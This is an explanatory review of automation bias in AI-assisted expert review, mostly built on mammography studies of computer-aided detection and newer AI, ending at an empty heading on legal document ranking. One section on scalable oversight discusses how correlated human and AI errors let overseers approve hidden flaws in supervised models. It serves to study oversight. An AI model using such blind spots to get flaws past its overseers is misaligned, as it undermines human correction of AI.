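# Does AI assistance make expert reviewers better or more complacent at catching failures?

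## What does it mean for AI help to make a reviewer better or worse?

In AI-assisted review, a person checks complex work with a machine's help. Breast screening is one of the older examples. A radiologist looks at a woman's mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breasts, and decides whether to recall her for further tests. Since 1998, radiologists have had computer-aided detection software to help. The radiologist reads the images as usual, then switches on the software, which marks spots that may show signs of cancer, and looks again at those spots before deciding. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues explain in *Computer Aided Detection* that the marks serve only to draw attention, and that the radiologist still judges whether a marked spot is suspicious. Lawyers, auditors, hospital doctors and the people who check the output of AI systems now use similar aids.

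An aid that marks suspicious areas on an image gives the radiologist a second look, but it can also make the radiologist's own search less thorough. A radiologist who has come to expect a mark on anything suspicious may search the unmarked areas less carefully and miss a cancer that they would have found unaided. The net effect depends on how many more cancers radiologists find because of the marks, compared with how many they miss because an area was unmarked.

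Two rates describe how well a reviewer does. Sensitivity, which lawyers searching for relevant documents call recall, is the share of real failures that the reviewer catches. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer leaves unflagged. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are failures, depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all reviewed cases that are failures. Suppose a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks 1,000 cases. If 200 contain failures, the reviewer catches 160 and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 sound ones, so precision is 80%. If only 10 contain failures, the same reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags about 50, so precision drops to 14%.

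### Errors that come from the aid

Most of the terms for how automated help can make people worse at catching problems come from aviation. In simulated cockpit tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found that people with an imperfect automated aid missed events that people without one caught. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence, found the problem in experts as well as novices, and explained it largely by where people direct their attention.

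In one such experiment, described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students worked through 100 events in a simple flight simulation. Each event, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone, required the correct response on a set of buttons. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges could not. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on their screens.

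A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a failure because the aid did not flag it, and a commission error when they accept a wrong suggestion from the aid. A commission error can also let a failure through if the aid mistakenly declares a case sound and the reviewer accepts that judgment.

Automation bias means letting an aid's output replace one's own search and judgement. Complacency is the narrower problem of checking less closely because the aid has usually been right. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object that talk of complacency blames the reviewer's diligence when quite different mechanisms can produce the same misses. One is a shift in the reviewer's threshold. A radiologist working alone might recall a patient on a borderline sign, to be safe, but wait when the software's marks are about to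 appear. If no mark appears, the patient is not recalled, even though the radiologist never reversed a decision or broke a rule. Misses can occur even among people who distrust the tool, because its false marks take time and attention that the rest of the image needed.

Some reliance on the absence of a flag is also rational. Suppose an aid flags 90% of failures and, because its makers tuned it to miss little, also flags half of the sound cases. If 1% of all cases contain failures, an unflagged case has only a 0.2% chance of containing one, a fifth of the starting risk. A busy reviewer has good reason to spend less time on unflagged cases, and ignoring the missing flag would discard useful information. But the failures that remain among those cases then get the lightest check.

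A reviewer over-relies on an AI aid when they do worse with it than without it on cases where it is wrong, and under-relies when they fail to use it on cases where it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance more loosely, as accepting incorrect advice. This also counts people who would have made the same mistake unaided, so it overstates the harm done by the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure that compares people's answers before and after the advice, and counts over-reliance only when someone gives up a right answer for a wrong one. When the first answer and the advice agree, this comparison doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice. Asking for an answer first also alters the task, since earlier experiments suggest that committing to an answer before seeing the advice reduces over-reliance, as Jain, Bridgers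 and colleagues note in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

Ignoring correct AI advice can be a larger problem than following wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI advisers, the teams passed up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them. They abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with a right answer.

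### What each form of help does to the reviewer's view

A mark is a mild form of help because it points to one spot and the reviewer can still see the whole. But people easily read more into a mark than its designers intended. Alberdi and colleagues quote a radiologist who treated one as a second opinion, saying of an image, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go".

A ranking determines what the reviewer sees first and, if the time or budget runs out partway down the list, what the reviewer sees at all. Lawyers who search millions of documents for a lawsuit rely on such rankings, and however carefully they read, they will miss any document below the cut-off. An alert instead interrupts the reviewer to prompt action, and the rules for responding may leave little room for judgement. Alberdi and colleagues point out, for example, that pilots have strict orders to treat every message from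 a collision-avoidance system as genuine.

A summary replaces the source, so the reviewer can check whether it makes sense and is consistent, but can find an omission only by going back to the original. A draft or a verdict supplies the answer, which changes the reviewer's task from finding failures to deciding whether to agree. A critique gives the reviewer specific claims of fault to test. It is useful when those claims are sound, but it can mislead when it makes a fluent objection to a passage with nothing wrong in it.

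Real products mix these forms. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind could show search results, selected quotations, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers switched these parts on and off to see how each affected users. "AI assistance" is therefore too broad a category to judge as a whole. Two studies of the same model on the same task may reach different results because one showed users evidence and the other showed them answers.

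### Three comparisons, and what each hides

Studies of AI help compare assisted reviewers with unaided ones, or with the AI alone, or they split the results by whether the AI was right. The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. Doctors with the model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%, so the assisted doctors did about as well as unaided doctors but 16 points worse than the model.

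Comparing aided reviewers with unaided ones suits a hospital or law firm deciding whether to buy a tool for its existing staff. It cannot show whether the staff add anything to what the tool would have done alone. It also doesn't show how much reviewers rely on the tool, since their average performance would be unchanged if they ignored it or if following it caused as many errors as it prevented. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the related point that studies of joint accuracy do not address over-reliance or under-reliance.

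Comparison with the AI alone sets a harder standard. People and AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone, which is unusual. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that on average the combination did worse than the better of the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats complementarity as the most demanding goal of human oversight, above detecting errors or taking over when the system fails. But merely matching the AI's score can be worthless for safety, because a reviewer who copied all its answers would do so and catch none of its mistakes.

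Splitting results by whether the AI was right can reveal effects that overall accuracy hides. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 raters judge 3,957 items, answering questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer from three raters on each item. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Shi and colleagues caution that these are observational comparisons between conditions, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

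Separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong has limits too. It requires cases with known answers, which ordinary review lacks. It also requires an unaided score on the same cases, because those an AI gets wrong are often hard for people as well. Unaided raters scored 36.7% on the items Sonnet got wrong, far below their overall average. The importance of a fall in accuracy on the AI's errors also depends on how often the AI errs. The 16-point fall matters with Sonnet, which erred on about a third of items, but would be minor with a model that erred on one in a thousand.

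### The break-even condition

A short calculation brings these quantities together. Suppose an aid flags a share *s* of all failures. With its help, reviewers' detection rate rises by *g* on the failures it flags and falls by *l* on the failures it does not. Their overall detection rate then changes by *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*, and help pays only if

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *l*

An invented example shows how much the result depends on *s*. Unaided reviewers catch 70% of failures, whether or not the aid would have flagged them. Assisted reviewers catch 90% of the flagged failures and 50% of the unflagged ones, so *g* and *l* are both 20 points. If the aid flags 80 failures out of 100, the reviewers catch 72 of those and 10 of the other 20, and the total rises from 70 to 82. If it flags only 40, the same catch rates give 36 of those and 30 of the other 60, and the total falls to 66. The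 aid breaks even when *s* equals *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*), which is 50% here.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) derive the same balance from single decisions in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. Because decisions that are right both with and without the aid cancel out, the change in the chance of a correct decision equals the chance that the aid turns a wrong decision right, minus the chance that it turns a right decision wrong.

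In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68. Leaving aside the six events with wrong instructions, the aid announced 88 of 94, so *s* was about 94%. It raised correct responses on the announced events by about 13 points and lowered detection of the unannounced ones by about 38. With the same *g* and *l*, an aid that announced fewer than about three quarters of the events would have left students worse off than no aid. People might trust a worse aid less, which would reduce the loss, but there is some reason to doubt that they would adjust enough. Skitka reports that students with the aid put its reliability in announcing events at only 81%, well below the true figure, and they still missed many more of the unannounced events than students without it.

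For an aid that supplies answers, *s* becomes the share of items on which the AI is right. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items that Shi and colleagues used. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points on those items, which added 4.8 points to the overall figure, and fell by 16.1 points on the rest, which subtracted 5.6, for a small net drop. The study's other aid used Google's Gemini to break each item into subtasks and to fill in answers where the model was confident. With this aid, accuracy fell by a similar amount where the model was wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%, but rose by 11.5 points where it was right, and overall accuracy rose by 2 points. The Gemini aid did better overall, but with both aids people did worse where the AI was wrong, and those are the items that matter for catching its errors.

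### Human and machine as one system

A reviewer and an AI aid are usually not independent safeguards, because the failures that escape the aid are usually harder than average for the person. If each misses 20% of failures, both together will therefore usually miss more than the 4% that multiplying the two rates gives. In mammography data that Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography* (2005), 50 readers working without help on the same 60 cancers made 741 misses in total, 427 of them on cancers that the software had also failed to mark correctly.

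Correlated failures of this kind keep *g* small, because the aid mostly points to things the reviewer would have found anyway. Assistance can also strengthen the correlation. If reviewers search less where the aid flags nothing, its misses can cause them to miss the same things. For both reasons, Alberdi and colleagues argue for judging reader and software as a single system. Making the software more sensitive may not improve the final result if the additional cancers it detects are easy to find. A tool with worse average performance could help more if it performed well on the cases its users tend to miss.

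The break-even condition counts only the failures that reviewers catch, so false alarms must be measured separately. Reviewers could meet the condition by flagging more of everything, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity and requires no better judgement. Povyakalo and colleagues rate readers' skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader who recalls patients at random scores zero. Even this score doesn't account for the consequences of a false alarm, which may be an afternoon's work in an audit or a needless biopsy in screening. The AI's false alarms can also reduce detection, because a reader who has dismissed many obviously wrong marks may dismiss the correct one among them.

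The condition also treats all failures as equal. Suppose help lets reviewers catch ten more minor failures but makes them miss one more grave failure, which does a hundred times the damage of a minor one. They catch nine more failures overall, but the harm that gets through grows by the equivalent of ninety minor failures. Alberdi and colleagues observe that a medical aid may lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a particular age or ethnic group. A study's headline figure does not show this shift in risk.

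These balances matter a great deal for scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not reliably judge alone. (Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term amplified oversight.) Developers train models partly on human judgements of their output, so when overseers approve a hidden error, training can reinforce it. An AI assistant strengthens supervision only if overseers gain more from what it flags than they lose on what it misses, and an assistant that resembles the supervised model may well miss the flaws that model is prone to. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of Sonnet and Gemini were more closely correlated (0.60) than the errors of people and a model (0.41), so human judgement contributed information that a second model did not. When the raters had AI help, their errors moved closer to the model's.

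## Does computer assistance help radiologists find more cancers?

Breast screening is a good place to test the break-even condition because most of the cancers that radiologists miss later appear in cancer registries.

Regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, but in 2001 US radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 the federal health insurance programmes began to pay more for readings with CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms for women on Medicare, the programme for older Americans, and the yearly cost had passed $400 million. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, examined whether patients benefited from this spending.

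One study compared 495,818 digital mammograms that US radiologists read using computer-aided detection (CAD) between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 that radiologists read without it. A reading counted as a miss if the radiologist saw nothing suspicious and a tumour registry recorded breast cancer within a year. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without CAD. The only increase with CAD was in detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so unfamiliarity does not explain the result.

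These figures compare different radiologists, and the ones who used CAD may have been better or worse to begin with. But 107 of the 271 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without, so Lehman and colleagues could compare the same radiologists' performance with and without it. Sensitivity in this group was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds that a radiologist would catch a given cancer were about half as high with CAD as without (odds ratio 0.53).

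That number is worrying but uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97, and 1 would mean no effect. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include roughly 230 cancers at the rate found in the whole dataset. Mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD, and a radiologist who worked at both kinds of clinic may have seen different patients at each. Lehman and colleagues also advise caution about this subgroup. Their data give strong evidence that CAD brought no benefit in ordinary practice and weaker evidence that it did harm.

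False marks partly explain the lack of benefit from CAD. If CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, the most favourable estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, it would reveal about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened. The radiologist would have to recognise the mark on that cancer among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

### How an average can hide both help and harm

CAD may influence radiologists' individual decisions even when it doesn't change their average performance. In a British trial from the early 2000s, fifty readers, mostly radiologists and specially trained radiographers, judged 180 cases both with and without CAD, and neither their sensitivity nor their specificity changed significantly. But Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, examined the individual decisions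 and found that readers had changed their minds about the same case about 28% of the time. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since experts often disagree with themselves on a second viewing. However, when readers had been unsure about a healthy woman without CAD, they tended to move towards not recalling her when they had it, apparently because the absence of a mark reassured them.

Reassurance helps when a woman is healthy, but the trial contained too few cancers that the software had missed to show what reassurance does when she has cancer. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them cancers. They chose the cancers so that CAD had marked only 10 correctly. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on the other nine. Twenty readers from the trial reviewed the cases with CAD and recalled 52% of the women with cancer. This was lower than the researchers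 had expected, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. Those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| What CAD did on the cancer | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Readers were not randomly assigned to use CAD. The researchers recruited the comparison group only after seeing the first results, and the table gives some reason to worry that the two groups differed. Readers with CAD did 9 points worse even on cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped. They also correctly decided not to recall slightly more of the healthy women, 90% against 86%. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they suggest that the readers with CAD were less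 inclined to recall anyone, which would make them miss faint cancers most often. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the groups, which was 13 points on cancers with misplaced marks and 25 points on cancers with no marks. The absence of marks seems to have had an effect of its own.

Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Six experienced readers later examined all 30, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their judgments to exclude six cases as undetectable by mammography. For the remaining 24, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without. For those among the 24 with no CAD mark, it was 33% with CAD and 54% without.

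The readers with CAD were largely unaware that anything was wrong. The software had missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30% in the trial. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual share, and five thought its marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra misses. Readers may have stopped searching too soon when they saw no marks. Or they may have found the suspicious area themselves and then decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Telling readers to search harder would not prevent the second kind of miss.

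In the original trial, every reader judged every case both with and without CAD, which avoids comparing unequal groups. Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed its data by modelling the chance that a given reader would recall a given cancer, based on the share of readers who missed that cancer unaided and the reader's own skill score without CAD. On the 45 easier cancers, CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more detections in almost 2,000 readings. On the 15 harder cancers, each missed unaided by at least half of the readers, it lowered the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 percentage points, or about 13 more misses in 89 readings. The average over all readers and cancers shows no visible effect because it combines these two changes.

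This analysis was exploratory. The researchers chose the cutoffs between better and worse readers, and between easier and harder cancers, after seeing where effects appeared in their results, which makes the confidence intervals narrower than they should be. People selected for an unusually good first performance also tend to do worse the next time, with or without a computer. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the fall, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. Still, six readers is a very small sample, and when the researchers split the cancers by whether CAD had marked them correctly, they found no significant effect in either group. The pattern justifies looking for opposing effects in other data, but it is too weak to predict which radiologists an aid will harm.

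The same reanalysis gives firmer evidence of why CAD helped so little. The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers, but even without it, the less discriminating readers caught 90% of those. It correctly marked only four of the 15 harder ones.

### Where radiologists look when they have newer AI

Newer systems produce far fewer false alarms. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured 0.12 false marks per case for a Google system and cite an earlier British study that found 1.59 for conventional CAD. When most cases have no marks, radiologists have more reason to take a mark seriously, but an unmarked image should also be more reassuring. A better aid may therefore help radiologists more with the cancers it flags and hinder them more with the ones it misses.

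Eye tracking can show whether readers search less when the AI marks nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they judged 60 cases. The readers judged the cases first without AI and then, six weeks later, with marks from a commercial system made by Lunit. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

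On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they worked with the AI. This means that the typical reader recalled five or six of the 14 women instead of ten.

On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, although following the marks would have lowered it. Low scores may explain some of the improvement. The system rated suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and displayed anything that scored 10 or more, so a mark could have a score low enough to suggest little danger. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one healthy case in which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious in that case without AI, and only two did with it.

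A simpler explanation is that the readers were less inclined to recall anyone in the second round. All ten did the AI reading second, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the order. Between the two rounds, recalls fell by 18 points on the healthy cases with false alarms and by 32 points on the cancers that the AI missed. A general reluctance to recall could explain a good part of the 32-point drop, though probably not all of it.

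The changes in gaze were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) a second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations also became slightly shorter, lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) gives these as 54 and 56 seconds, an apparent error, since both are longer than the reading itself.) Taib and colleagues' abstract reports the shorter fixations for the false alarms, while AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers. Hall quotes the researchers as saying that gaze did not change where the AI was right.

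Differences of this size don't easily explain why readers missed four or five more cancers out of 14. Readers seem to have searched a little less, but many of them probably looked at the cancer and didn't report it, which is the second explanation Alberdi and colleagues gave for misses with CAD.

A Dutch-led eye-tracking experiment a year earlier had found a much more favorable result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, although neither change was statistically significant. With AI, the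 radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). Their total reading time hardly changed.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, but it is also narrower, and it is efficient only if the cancer lies in the area the AI picked out. Jessie Gommers accepted in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* that over-reliance could lead to missed cancers, but thought the risk relatively low because AI now reads mammograms about as well as radiologists do. That accuracy affects how often the AI errs but doesn't reduce the damage when it does, and an AI that only equals radiologists still misses a fair number of cancers.

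Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, compares the Nottingham results with another study published in *Radiology* the same month, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he attributes the difference between the results to the human readers rather than the algorithm. Readers surely matter, but so does the choice of test set. Whoever the readers are, almost any aid will look dangerous if the AI misses 35% of the cancers in the set, and the same aid will look good if it misses very few.

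### The Swedish trial

The best evidence from routine screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

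The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening also found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

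The saving in work came from using the AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination. The software scored every examination for risk on a scale of 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists saw the scores, and on examinations that scored 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas. MASAI therefore compared two ways of running a screening service, so the 6.7-point gain in sensitivity does not measure how much the marks alone help a radiologist find cancers.

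Extra human reading cannot explain the gain, because no woman in the AI group was initially assigned more radiologists than she would have been in the comparison group. Sorting could explain some of it, because a radiologist who opens an examination from the highest-risk category knows that cancer is much more likely than usual, and will probably look longer and recall the woman more readily, even without a mark. The trial did not test the marks, scores and sorting separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

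The published figures of 82 interval cancers and 80.5% sensitivity in the AI group imply that its radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening. The same calculation gives about 262 for the comparison group. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to 420 and 355. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, and chance would not usually create a gap of 65. The most likely reason is that AI-supported screening found cancers while similar ones in the comparison group went undetected throughout the follow-up.

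Hidden cancers do not count as misses, so 73.8% probably overstates the sensitivity of standard screening. But finding a hidden cancer helps a woman only if it would have harmed her, and the small drop in interval cancers does not show how often that was the case. Somewhat reassuringly, the gain in sensitivity appeared for invasive cancers and not for cancers in situ, whereas the older CAD had increased detection only of cancers in situ.

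### How a large loss can fit with an overall gain

The break-even condition explains most of the apparent conflict between the fall from 71% to 39% and a trial in which AI support raised sensitivity. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and 500 have cancer, about the rate in the US data. If the AI flags 90% of the cancers, it catches 450 and misses 50. A 32-point drop in detection among those 50 means radiologists find 16 fewer cancers. They make up for that if they catch 16 more of the 450 flagged cancers, a gain of about 3.6 points.

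If the AI flags only 70% of the cancers, it misses 150, and the same 32-point drop in detection on those means radiologists find 48 fewer cancers. To make up for this, they would have to find about 13.7 percentage points more of the 350 flagged cancers, which is hard when they already find most of them unaided. The readers in the British trial caught about 90% of the easier cancers unaided, so they could not have improved that much on those cases.

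MASAI did better than break even, with an overall rise of 6.7 points. If radiologists lost 32 points on the cancers the AI missed, that rise would require an 11-point gain on the cancers it flagged if the AI caught 90% of all cancers, or a 23-point gain if it caught 70%. A 23-point gain is hard to believe, since two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. Either the Swedish software caught well over 70% of the cancers, or radiologists in the clinic lost much less on its misses than the British readers did in the laboratory, or the sorting accounted for much of the rise.

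The catch rate depends heavily on which cancers are counted. In the British trial, CAD correctly marked 36 of the 40 cancers that screening had found, but only nine of the 20 interval cancers. The newer system that Warren and colleagues tested has the same weakness. It flagged about 94% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, 27% of those that appeared before the next round, and 29% of those that radiologists found at the next round. Overall, it flagged about 60% of the 723 cancers. At that rate, offsetting a 32-point loss on the cancers the system misses would take a 21-point gain on those it flags.

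But a 32-point loss can't apply to all of those cancers, because radiologists working alone already miss most of the ones that surface later. The Nottingham experiment used cancers that the AI missed and unaided readers mostly found. In the data from Warren and colleagues, the nearest equivalent is the 6% of screen-detected cancers that the AI did not flag. If the 32-point loss applies only to those, a gain of about 2 points on the other 94% would offset it.

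Before buying an AI aid, a screening service would want to know how many cancers its radiologists now catch that the AI would not flag. Neither the AI's standalone catch rate nor average accuracy shows this, but the service can find out by running the software on old images and comparing the results with its radiologists' decisions. Old cases can't show how many of those cancers radiologists would miss when using the AI, because that depends on how they respond to its marks.

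### Rare cancers and crowded test sets

Radiologists' behaviour in the laboratory may be a poor guide to ordinary screening, because almost every screening mammogram is normal. People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. They want stronger evidence before they report a finding, and they stop searching sooner.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancers never rose above about 1% of the images. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but could not tell the planted cases from real patients. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in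 one sitting and missed only 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their department had missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be due to chance.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Nobody's health depended on the laboratory readings, and in the clinic each radiologist saw a different handful of the planted cases. Evans and colleagues argue in reply that radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients appeared real, and so should have missed fewer cancers in the clinic. The cases also had CAD overlays, so CAD did not eliminate the effect.

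In most laboratory tests of AI, a third to a half of the cases are cancers, so the unaided readers are unusually alert. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, show how much this can distort a comparison. They had the original screening decisions for 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three radiologists then read the set, first without AI and six weeks later with it, each time following the full routine of two readings and a joint discussion.

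| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists in ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

In the laboratory, the radiologists' skill, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.48 without the AI and 0.61 with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught before and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23, but they also recalled many fewer healthy women. The laboratory cases included so many cancers that the radiologists had begun to recall far more women than anyone would in practice. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so using it brought their recall rate back towards normal.

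In the clinic, the AI might well have raised radiologists' sensitivity. The original radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers, compared with the AI's 69%, so drawing them towards the AI's threshold could have helped them catch more. This is a guess, since the original readers were different people and could consult patients' histories. The same aid could therefore lower sensitivity in a test and raise it in the clinic, depending on how sensitive the readers are without it.

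Low scores may also have reassured readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The software in the Swedish study came from the same company and also displayed marks that scored 10 or more, but it counted an examination as positive only from a score of 40. A mark scoring 35 could therefore appear on an examination that the software classed as negative. A reader who knew this scale could reasonably take such a mark to mean that the AI had analyzed the area and rated it as not very suspicious.

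Test sets with a high proportion of cancers can also hide harm. If the AI catches 90% of cancers and five women in 1,000 have one, a radiologist sees a cancer that the AI missed about once in 2,000 examinations. Months may pass in which every unmarked image turns out to be healthy, and nothing reminds the radiologist to keep searching. In a test set with a dozen AI failures among 60 cases, an attentive reader may grow suspicious. Most of the readers that Alberdi and colleagues questioned had not, which suggests that this protection is weak, but radiologists in the clinic lack even that. The drop in detection of cancers that the AI misses could therefore be larger in practice than in any of these experiments.

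The timing of the marks also matters when cancers are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports laboratory searches in which some participants saw the marks from the start and others saw them only after an initial search. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. They missed more of the correctly marked cancers (11%, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks at once), but the marks did less harm to their detection of the other cancers.

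With a realistic mix of patients, radiologists may also reject the AI when it is right. Warren and colleagues used the records of 45,602 women from two London screening centres, where two people normally read each mammogram and further readers settle the doubtful cases. The researchers replaced the second reader's historical decision with the AI's and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that now needed a ruling. Sensitivity was low by design because the researchers counted every cancer found during more than three years of follow-up. It was 49.2% with the AI as second reader and 48.0% with two people, while specificity was 96.8% with the AI and 96.5% with two people. The number of initial readings fell by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the AI could not process.

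Most of the chance to find cancers years earlier was lost when the pairs gave their rulings. Before the rulings, the human reader, the AI or both had recalled 32% of the women whose cancers appeared between screening rounds, and 34% of those whose cancers radiologists found at the next round. With two human readers, the figures were 15% and 13%. After the rulings, both figures fell to about 8 to 9% with the AI and 6% without it.

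The pairs had overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom had cancers that the original screening had missed. The readers had good reasons to doubt the AI. In 36 of the 84 women for whom the researchers knew where the cancer was, the AI had marked only wrong places. Unlike the readers, it also could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and an area that has not changed in three years looks less alarming. Above all, the readers also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer, so they were right 96% of the time when they rejected its advice. To catch all 93 cancers by accepting all those recalls, the programme would have had to call back about 25 healthy women for each cancer.

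## Does machine ranking help lawyers find the documents that matter?

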